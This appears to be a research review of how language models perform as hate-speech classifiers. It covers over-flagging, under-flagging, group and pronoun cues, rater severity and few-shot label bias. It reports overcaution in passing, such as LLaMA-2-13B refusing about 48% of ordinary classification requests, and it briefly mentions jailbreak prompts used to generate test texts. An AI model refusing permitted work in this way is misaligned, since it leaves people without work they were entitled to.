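*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with its reasoning mode switched on. The paper repeated an earlier study of hate speech written by language models and used GPT-5-mini to label 16,524 new texts, which were too many to read. Before that, it checked the model against human labels on the original study's 7,838 texts. Those texts concern 34 identity groups, and about 46% of them are hateful by the human labels.

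GPT-5-mini had a recall of 91.8% and a precision of 81.7%. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts hateful and 270 hateful texts non-hateful, so nearly three-quarters of its errors were over-flagging. It flagged only about 52% of the texts, and its false positive rate was about 18%. The smaller open models over-flagged much more, although they were tested with different texts and prompts.

Becker and colleagues then labelled 900 of the new texts by hand and again found that GPT-5-mini over-flagged. It wrongly labelled 58 texts hateful and 19 not hateful, and its precision was 78.5%. It disagreed with the human labels on 36% of the texts from OPT, an older model from Meta, usually by calling a harmless text hateful, but on only 1% of those from GPT-3.5. The smaller, older models sometimes produced incoherent text, and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training often led to swearing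 without hate, both of which could be hard to label.

On the original texts, the fine-tuned classifier TweetHate had almost the same F1 as GPT-5-mini (0.864 against 0.865) and a higher precision, 89.2%. GPT-5-mini's general ability did not lead to fewer false alarms, even though it is the newer model. Machines wrote all the texts in response to templates, so the result may not hold for comments written by people.

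Evidence from other languages is mixed. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a detection system for English, French and Greek with two set-ups, one using Claude and one using Llama-based models. It reports that both had lower precision in Greek than in the other two languages. The paper attributes this to over-flagging, but lower precision alone does not prove that.

### When a model sees many sentences at once

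A model that classifies one sentence at a time has no information about how common hate is in the rest of the data. With Llama-3-8B's recall and false positive rate on IHC, it would flag about 75% of sentences if half were hateful, and still about 61% if only 5% were.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed the model numbered sentences together in one long prompt and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They varied the share of harmful sentences (5%, 10%, 25% or 50%) and the prompt length (600 to 6,000 tokens), and repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. The flag rates were much closer to the true share than in the tests that showed one sentence at a time.

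With long prompts, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones, and recall was lower than when they judged each sentence separately. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long prompt helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but that the model does not attend to each sentence closely enough to find them. Macro-F1 for long prompts was highest when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. On the hate and offensive language datasets, long prompts gave a slightly better macro-F1 than single sentences when few sentences were harmful, but single sentences did better when 25% or more were.

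A second experiment kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones. Precision and recall both fell. Lower prevalence alone would reduce precision but not recall, so the models were missing sentences they had found in shorter lists. Llama-3-8B also found harmful sentences more often in the first third of the prompt than in the last third.

The researchers drew the sentences at random to control the share that was harmful, so the sentences were unrelated to one another. In a real discussion thread, neighbouring comments would help clarify what a comment means. The experiment is therefore better evidence about batch labelling than about giving a model the conversation around a post.

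### Models that miss most of the hate

Some of the clearest counterexamples to over-flagging come from Balkan languages. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested commercial models on 4,500 comments, of which 51% were toxic. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 58%, so it flagged about 32% of the comments. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 35%, so all three flagged too few. Adding context to the prompt raised recall into the high seventies for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with precision still above 79%. The low recall is more surprising because the label was toxicity, which is broader than hate speech.

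Memes have produced even lower recall. For *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 Arabic memes and asked native speakers to label them, counting a meme as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic. About 34% of the 1,000 memes in the test set were hateful. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, had these results with zero-shot prompts, with flag rates and precision calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

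| Model | Recall | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46% | 78% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 32% | 80% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 85% | 11% |

The other open models found between 6% and 23% of the hateful memes. Kmainasi and colleagues call low recall the main failure of zero-shot prompting on this task. They reviewed Gemini-2.5-Pro's mistakes and found that it had usually read the dialect correctly and recognised the picture, but then treated a sectarian or misogynistic attack as humour or satire. Its false positives were mostly crude jokes that the annotators had judged offensive but not hateful. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B found 66% of the hateful memes, so a model of this kind can learn to detect most of them.

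Results were similar for English memes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 memes, half of them hateful. Zero-shot recall was 51% for GPT-4o mini, 38% for LLaVA-7B, 37% for Claude 3 Haiku and 34% for Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-7B flagged about 36% to 37% of the memes, and Qwen2-7B flagged about 24%. Claude 3 Haiku's flag rate cannot be calculated because its published precision and recall figures for the two classes are inconsistent.

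The prompt may have contributed to the missed hate. Chowdhury and colleagues call it zero-shot, but it shows the required format with a sample answer of "non-hateful". They did not test the opposite sample answer, so the size of any effect is unknown. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku also made a familiar kind of false positive. Both flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" and claimed in their written reasons that the text was derogatory. A model that misses most hateful memes can therefore still flag a harmless one because it names a group.

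The Balkan comments that models under-flagged were text, so under-flagging is not limited to images. The meme datasets also differ from the text datasets in language, humour and the background knowledge they require, and none of these studies gave a model the same content both as text and as an image, so the difference in flagging cannot be attributed to format alone.

### Different models, identical sentences

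Comparisons between studies mix the effect of the model with that of the data. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) avoided this by giving seven systems the same set of more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences. Four of the systems were prompted general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, which return scores without a prompt.

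The researchers built the 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, and they ended most of them with an incitement. They also made positive and neutral sentences about the same groups. The prompt for the general models didn't define hate speech or give examples, because they wanted to see what each model would count as hate speech by default.

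Average scores for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Among the prompted models, GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797. These averages are not flag rates, and a score of 0.6 may mean different things in different systems. Because the sentences are hateful by design, a high average indicates sensitivity rather than false alarms.

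The choice of target group is more directly relevant to over-flagging. For hostile sentences about "woke people", GPT-4o averaged 0.464, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.538, DeepSeek V3 0.646 and Mistral Large 0.739. Flagging such sentences is correct only if the definition of hate speech covers political groups. A prompt without a definition leaves that decision to the model, and the models differ.

The systems also differ on slurs in friendly sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence saying that all members of the group "are great people". The other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Whether the first two are over-sensitive is debatable, because many people would object to the slur even in a compliment.

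### Whether models ever flag most comments

Prompted models do flag "most comments" in some tests, but this means little on a balanced test set, where a perfect classifier flags half. A stricter test is whether a model flags more than half the comments when fewer than half are hateful or abusive. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both do this on IHC and OffensEval, which accounts for four of the 25 model-dataset pairs in the two tables above with unbalanced text datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna's result on HateXplain is a fifth case, so the problem has not been confined to small or old models, although GPT-6 Sol flagged well under half of the same posts.

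Milder over-flagging is much more common. The flag rate exceeded the true share in 17 of the 25 pairs, though by less than two points in three of them. Almost all of the other eight pairs are results for Flan-T5 and OPT-IML. Over-flagging is therefore the more frequent error on English text, but the results for GPT-5 and Gemini on Arabic memes and for GPT-4.1 on Balkan comments show that prompted models do not always over-flag.

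*Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result, but it probably does not show how a prompted model behaves. Llama-3-8B, without fine-tuning, had an accuracy of 22% on Urdu comments in Latin script. Only 18% of the comments were toxic, and the published averages imply that the model labelled more than 90% of all the comments toxic. However, the paper describes no prompt. It says that the software chose the class with the highest probability, and it reports an even lower accuracy, 18%, for multilingual BERT, which does not follow written instructions. Most likely, both models had an untrained classification head, which would make their labels close to arbitrary.

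Nearly every comment on a real feed is harmless, so a model's flag rate there is close to its false positive rate. Llama-3-8B had a false positive rate of about 60% on IHC, but many harmless sentences in that dataset concern the same groups and disputes as the hateful ones. On JigsawToxic, which consists of Wikipedia comments and is 89% harmless, its rate was about 30%, and Qwen2.5's was about 13%.

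## Why models flag comments that are not hateful

Researchers have proposed five main causes of over-flagging. Models may react to particular groups, topics or words, treat offensive speech as hate, or confuse quoting hate with expressing it. Safety training may have made them flag more comments. Some "false positives" may also be reasonable disagreements with the reference labels. The evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others, and several of the best experiments measured toxicity, which is broader than hate speech.

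### Groups and topics as cues

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models react when a comment mentions a minority group together with an unpleasant subject. To isolate the effect of the group, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, changed only the group in sentences from HateCheck, an English set of short test sentences. They used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that exist in seven versions: for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four commercial models labelled every sentence and gave a short reason for each label.

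For each template, Wang and Song took a model's error on one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtracted its average error on the other six. They averaged these differences over all templates to get that group's excess error. If a model flags a harmless sentence only when it is about Muslims, the difference for Muslims is 1. If it flags all seven versions, the difference is 0 for every group.

Without matched templates, GLM-5.3-Flash seemed biased. It flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 false positives about Black people used reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves and which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On matched templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), and most other gaps in false positives also shrank towards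 zero.

The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that naming one group instead of another causes many false alarms. But it compares the groups only with each other. A model that flagged harmless sentences about all seven groups equally often would show no difference between them, so naming any group at all may still cause false alarms. The templates also contain little of the grim news that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

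The targeted group made more difference to which hateful sentences the models missed. Hy4 Preview missed sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" non-hateful and described it as strong personal dislike. When the sentence was about trans people, Hy4 called it hate speech targeting a protected characteristic. The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups.

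The reason a model gives for a label may not reflect how it arrived at that label, so Wang and Song treat these reasons only as stated criteria. Hy4's stated criteria for hate speech were narrower when the target was women. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when the definition was added.

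A comment's topic may also lead a model to flag it. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected short news comments that were not toxic and contained no offensive terms, and compared those a model flagged with those it passed. They prompted the same model to describe an imagined author and situation for each comment. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated forum debate. The researchers then used a text-similarity model to check whether each topic was closer to the imagined scene or to the comment itself. A topic's score was the share of comments for which it was closer to the scene, minus the share for which it was closer to the comment.

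The topics of debate, conspiracy and politics scored considerably higher for flagged comments than for unflagged ones in all three models tested. The difference was close to zero for the topic of Black people. This is only a correlation, since a curt comment may be more likely both to be flagged and to suggest an argument.

To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues put different introductions, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented", before the same 5,000 harmless comments. The table gives the false positive rates.

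| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral ("something", "someone") | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The Republican introduction more than doubled GPT-3.5's rate, but no introduction raised any rate by more than 1.2 points, so the effect of topic framing here is small. The introductions change the speaker as well as the topic, and they don't test how much a political subject inside the comment would matter.

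### The word "you"

Second-person words ("you", "your" and so on) are one of the strongest cues found so far. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments for toxicity. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. The human false positive rate rose only from 6% to 10%, measured by checking the label of one randomly chosen rater per comment against the majority of the other raters.

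Comments that say "you" might also be ruder, so Yue and Vance tested the pronoun's effect by editing it. Haiku labeled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Yue and Vance also changed "you" to "they" in replies that were at least two levels down in a thread and that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic. This lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%, and that of the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

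The pronoun "you" itself causes part of the over-flagging. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply answered did not solve the problem. The main task was labelling toxicity, but Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" when it labelled Gab conversations for hate speech.

### Offensive speech treated as hate

"You" often introduces a personal insult, and models tend to classify personal insults as hate speech. In the HateCheck experiment, all four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences. Wang and Song would have expected about three if the models' mistakes had been independent within each type of test sentence. All four models classified 24 of these sentences as hateful although HateCheck labels them non-hateful, because they abuse individuals or targets without protected status, such as "You are human garbage."

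The prompt did not define hate speech, so the models may have used a broader definition. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, but only on the seven-group templates, so it is unclear whether the definition would have corrected these 24 errors.

Offensive words also make false alarms more likely. Wang and colleagues took comments labeled harmless in three datasets and asked GPT-4o whether they were toxic. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the comments by whether they contained offensive terms. The false positive rates below come from their published counts.

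| Dataset | What the labels record | No offensive terms | Offensive terms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IsHate | Hate speech | 8% | 73% |
| SBIC | Offensiveness | 7% | 36% |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | 6% | 49% |

The 73% for IsHate overstates the model's error because GPT-4o was asked whether a comment was toxic, while the labels mark whether it was hate speech. A vulgar insult with no link to any group therefore counts as a false positive, even though "toxic" is a sensible answer to the question. Anyone who asks a model whether comments are offensive and uses its answers as hate speech labels will have the same problem, and the mismatch is even greater if the labels are meant to identify illegal speech.

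However, offensive words do not explain all false alarms. Most harmless comments contain no offensive words, and these comments produced about 42% of GPT-4o's false alarms across the three datasets.

Relying on offensive words can also make models miss offensive posts. Dönmez and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled posts containing profanity as offensive more often than human annotators did. The models also missed some offensive posts that used stereotypes but no profanity.

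### Quoted hate and reclaimed slurs

A model that gives too much weight to hateful words will also flag people who repeat them to object. HateCheck contains 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of them, or 16%. The errors were spread evenly over the groups. MiniMax's stated reasons mentioned the quotation but still counted the derogatory phrase against the writer. This suggests that the model treats repeating hate as hateful, rather than failing to detect the quotation marks, although again the stated reasons may not be the real cause. The test sentences are short and the quotations are easy to see, so posts that report abuse without quotation marks could be harder to classify.

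Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem, because the same word can be an attack or a term of solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general models and specialised moderation models on three slurs. The models often gave raised harassment and hate scores to posts that were probably reclaimed uses. WildGuard, a moderation model, correctly identified none of the reclaimed uses. Models also made the opposite error, most visibly with the slur for women, where they gave many derogatory uses hate scores close to zero. Both here and in Hy4's misses on HateCheck, hostility towards women was less likely to count as hate.

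### Safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which might also make the models more likely to label a text harmful. This training does sometimes interfere with classification. Dönmez and colleagues found that about 48% of LLaMA-2-13B's replies were refusals. In many of them, the model treated a question about whether a post was offensive as an offensive request. But refusing to classify a post is different from flagging it as hateful, so these replies don't show that safety training causes false positives.

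In tests by Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 over-predicted abuse, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML mostly under-predicted it. The researchers conjecture that tuning with human feedback, partly for safety, taught the first two models to label anything suspicious as abusive. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML had instead learned from instruction data that included abuse datasets, in which most examples are harmless. This plausibly explains both errors, but the four models also differ in size, developer and training data, and any of these differences could be responsible.

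Other comparisons do not fit the conjecture well. Dönmez and colleagues found no consistent difference between chat models and models trained only to follow instructions. Falcon, which they place in the instruction-only group, over-flagged heavily, while LLaMA-2-7B, a chat model tuned with human feedback, missed most offensive posts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Zephyr missed 73% of offensive texts and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others, while Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of non-hateful texts in a hate speech task.

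Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models that have extensive safety training with "uncensored" models that have little. The safety-trained models labelled hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%), so removing safety training is not a simple way to get a better classifier. Accuracy alone does not indicate which group flagged more comments.

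All of these studies compared finished models, and developers rarely publish how they trained them. For this reason, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which examines why models refuse harmless requests, mainly uses base models, so that researchers can control the training. It also reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Yet the Mistral-7B model that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested flagged 70% of sentences in a dataset where 38% were hateful. If the two versions behave alike, a model can over-flag heavily even though it complies with most harmful requests.

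A proper test of the safety-training hypothesis would involve training copies of one base model with and without safety data, then comparing their false positive rates on the same comments. None of these studies did that for hate speech, so the evidence for the hypothesis is only correlational.

### Measuring how readily models see hate

A false positive is a disagreement between a model and a reference label, but the raters who produced the label also disagree with one another. Some call any rude comment hateful, while others reserve the term for threats. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, separates how strict a rater is from how hateful a comment is. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this method to language models.

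They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about comments from a pool of 50,070. The questions range from whether the comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing, and one asks directly whether it is hate speech. For a rater choosing between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

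where *P*ₖ is the probability of the more hateful answer and *P*ₖ₋₁ that of the less hateful one. The comment's hatefulness is *θ*, and *δ* is how hard it is to get a hateful answer to that question. The rater's severity is *α*, and *τ*ₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*. A high severity means a high bar for calling something hateful, so raters with low severity flag more readily.

The method can separate these quantities because many raters judge overlapping sets of comments. If nearly everyone rates one comment as worse than another, the model gives the worse comment a higher *θ*. If one person rates the same comments as more hateful than other raters do, the model gives that person a lower *α*.

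Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity of nine language models, keeping the values for comments and questions fixed at those estimated from human ratings. They used 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater. The last column gives the chance that a model with each severity would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question if a rater with a severity of zero would be equally likely to answer yes or no.

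| Model | Severity | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

Half of human raters are also below the human median, so a low severity is not an error in itself. But a classifier replaces a panel of raters with a single one, and any of the nine models would shift the result in the same direction. More capable models tended to be closer to the human median. In a larger set of 33 models, severity rose with general capability (correlation 0.52).

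All nine models were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate speech question than their overall severity predicts, but they were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters but only 11% of the models judged that it called for mass killing. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the models take the severe questions more literally but tend to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near a mention of a targeted group. Zhang and colleagues had suggested much the same from different data. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training is the cause, but they did not test this.

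Severity also depended on who the comment was about. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models judged comments targeting Muslims more severely than their general severity predicts, and most judged comments targeting gay people less severely. These differences are clearer than in the HateCheck templates, possibly because the comments are real. They combine all ten questions, so they do not directly give false positive rates for hate speech.

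How readily a model flags comments depends partly on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four models flagged comments significantly less readily. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an answer that indicated more hate fell by almost half.

### When a false positive is a defensible disagreement

A comment's low severity score on the Rasch scale can't show that a model was wrong to flag it, because the scale's standard is the average human judgement. Whether a particular false positive is defensible depends on how the annotators decided on the label and on the prompt's instructions.

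Flagging a comment labeled "not hateful" is most defensible when the annotators disagreed. If two of five called the comment hateful, the reference label is "not hateful", but the flag matches the judgment of a large minority. A flag is also defensible when the prompt leaves open a question that the dataset's definition settles. If the prompt doesn't define "hateful", flagging "You are human garbage" is reasonable, though the flag is still useless to a platform with a narrower policy.

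Reference labels can also change with what annotators see. Yue and Vance report on a set of replies to news comments that two groups had labelled for toxicity. The original raters, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic. A second group, who also saw the comment it answered, called 1.2% toxic. The groups may have differed in other ways, but a model that disagrees with the original labels is not necessarily misreading the reply.

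Other false positives are much harder to defend. Guidelines often state that quoting hate to oppose it is not hateful, so MiniMax's 27 flags are errors under those guidelines. A label that changes when "you" becomes "they" in an otherwise harmless remark is also hard to defend as a judgment about toxicity.

Yue and Vance also checked whether Haiku was flagging rudeness that most raters had missed. They kept only comments that no rater had labeled "toxic" or marked for a more specific problem, such as an insult. Haiku still flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. Most comments had only four raters, so all of them may have missed rudeness in a few comments, but disagreement among raters cannot explain a rise this large.

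### Uneven errors and a general shift

A model with a low overall severity is more likely to flag any comment. Safety training would have the same effect if it made a model cautious in general, as would a preference for answering "hateful" regardless of the text. The effect matters most for borderline comments. Llama 3.3 70B's severity would raise a comment's chance of being flagged from 50% to 78%, but from 1% to only about 3.5%.

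The other causes would lead to errors on particular kinds of comments and writers. A model that treats offensive speech as hate mostly misflags people who swear or insult individuals. If it reacts to slurs, it misflags people who reclaim them, and if it reacts to quoted hate, it misflags people who quote it to oppose it, whichever group they are defending. Errors from topic cues would fall on political discussion, though the measured effect is small.

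A stricter cut-off can offset a model's general tendency to over-flag, but it does not remove errors that are more common on some kinds of comments than others. Yue and Vance set the cut-offs of seven models so that each flagged only as many comments as the human raters had called toxic. Even then, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment if it contained at least four second-person words as if it contained none. A single human rater was about 1.7 times as likely to do so.

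## How examples in a prompt can push a model towards one label

Label bias, a tendency to choose one label regardless of the comment, can shift a model's answers towards "hateful". The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt can create or strengthen this bias even when all their labels are correct. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a small version of GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.5% when the prompt contained a negative review followed by a positive one, but 51.3%, barely better than guessing, when the same two reviews were in the opposite order. With four demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% when only their order changed.

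### Majority, recency and common token bias

Zhao and colleagues attribute this instability to three biases. A model tends to give the label that appears most often in the demonstrations (majority label bias), to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias), and to choose label names that were common in its pretraining text (common token bias).

A model's bias towards the label of the last example can outweigh its bias towards the most common label. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the small GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of them were positive. When a prompt has only one example, both biases favour that example's label, and the model often repeated it. As a result, accuracy on a task with 14 topics fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

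Common token bias doesn't depend on demonstrations. On the same topic task, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist" with a zero-shot prompt, although the two topics were equally frequent. Whether the label is "hateful", "toxic" or "1" can therefore affect the flag rate, even if the instructions stay the same.

Together, these biases usually shift all the scores in one direction. With one of the film review prompts, the model's scores for "positive" were generally too high, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy, so the model could tell positive and negative reviews apart even though the prompt had shifted its scores.

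Adding more demonstrations did not reliably solve the problem, since accuracy still varied widely with 16. A larger model helped on some tasks. With four demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.6% accuracy on film reviews and varied little between sets of demonstrations. But it averaged 45.2% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

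### Vocabulary that suggests hate

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases into three types by source. Vanilla-label bias is the model's preference for certain label names regardless of context, and includes common token bias. Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including its template and the choice and order of its demonstrations. Domain-label bias comes from the typical vocabulary of the texts the model classifies.

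Fei and colleagues' main example of domain-label bias is the hate speech task TweetEval-hate, a nearly balanced set of tweets with labels for hate against immigrants or women. They drew words at random from these tweets and gave them to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, as if they were a tweet. The string was meaningless, yet GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. With random English words instead, its output was not biased towards either label.

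They measure domain-label bias as half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between these two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ |*P*(label | random English words) − *P*(label | random words from the dataset)|

If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias here is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.5 for two labels. This is consistent with the previous findings about topics and identity words as cues, but this test removes the sentence and leaves only the vocabulary.

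Demonstrations did not overcome the bias. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J with five different sets of eight randomly chosen demonstrations, and it labelled most tweets "hate" every time. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.328, with a standard deviation of 0.012, which is close to the 0.333 it would score by flagging every tweet in a balanced set. Across the 24 datasets in the study, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing where domain-label bias was large, whichever demonstrations it received.

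Demonstrations did not improve the average over three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language) either. GPT-J's macro-F1 was 0.560 with no demonstrations, 0.508 with eight and 0.537 with 16. The largest GPT-3 model also did slightly better without any. Demonstrations made the bias on the hate task a little worse, but much of it came from the tweets' vocabulary.

Domain-label bias would probably be smaller on an ordinary social media feed than on the test set. Fei and colleagues note that hate speech datasets often include harmless texts that look hateful. Charged words are therefore a poor guide to the label in these datasets.

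Changing the label names is one way to avoid domain-label bias. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", the bias largely disappeared and GPT-J's uncorrected score rose. But after they corrected for label bias, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results of the three pairs. Meaningless labels remove a misleading association, but they also prevent the model from using what it has already learned about the word "hate".

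### How attention can produce these biases

Language models combine information from different parts of a prompt through attention heads, small components that give each earlier token a weight and add up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) examined the heads of Llama-7B and GPT-J on five classification datasets, including the hate speech dataset ETHOS. They replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn what the labels meant only from the examples in the prompt.

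In each model, researchers identified six attention heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar", together about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B. Switching off the six heads that favoured the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

Yu and Ananiadou propose that the process works as follows. In the early layers, the label token of each demonstration gathers information about the text before it, while the last token of the prompt gathers information about the new comment. In later layers, the important heads compare that last token with each label token. The more similar a demonstration is to the new comment, the more weight its label gets. A head's output is the weighted sum

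*o* = Σ *α*ₚ*v*ₚ

where *α*ₚ is the weight on position *p* and *v*ₚ is the information the head takes from that position. The weights add up to 1.

Majority label bias follows from this sum. Suppose a prompt has three "hateful" demonstrations and one "not hateful", all equally similar to the new comment. If the head attends only to the four labels, each gets a weight of 0.25, so "hateful" gets 0.75 in total. When Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing one "foo" demonstration, the total weight fell on "foo" and rose on "bar".

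Recency bias arises because the model also encodes each token's position in the prompt, and this information increases the attention weights on later labels. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the positional information from the important heads, the weights moved back towards earlier demonstrations.

Changes based on this explanation only partly removed the biases. Boosting the label with fewer demonstrations reduced the effect of imbalance on accuracy by an average of 22%, and removing position information reduced the variation between demonstration orders by 17%. On ETHOS, removing position information lowered the standard deviation of Llama-7B's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.16, but GPT-J's only from 0.41 to 0.40. Position also affects the early layers, which this change did not alter. The experiments used meaningless labels, so they provide little evidence about the associations of a word like "hateful".

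A comment may resemble a demonstration in ways unrelated to hate, such as length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, chose long demonstrations for one class and short ones for the other. Models did worse on texts whose length did not match their class's demonstrations. The effect generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and grew as more were added, and Llama 3 8B was among the affected models. None of the datasets concerned hate speech, but a prompt with long hateful examples and short harmless ones could produce the same bias.

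### Prompts with one-sided labels

Majority label bias is most severe when every demonstration has the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six base models (without instruction training) of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on deciding whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on dog descriptions was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels.

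The change can be abrupt. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dog descriptions right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" labels. The position of the single "dog" demonstration also mattered. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

The models still derived the correct answers from the descriptions. When Liu checked which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favoured, the middle layers had the correct one almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels. The last few layers then replaced it with "cat". A prompt that illustrates a hate speech policy only with violations could similarly lead a model to replace a correct answer with "hate speech".

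Milder imbalances can have asymmetrical effects. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. Each prompt had four demonstrations, each with a verdict of "Yes" or "No".

| Demonstrations | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (two sets) | 55.0–55.5% | 61.5–66.0% |
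| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

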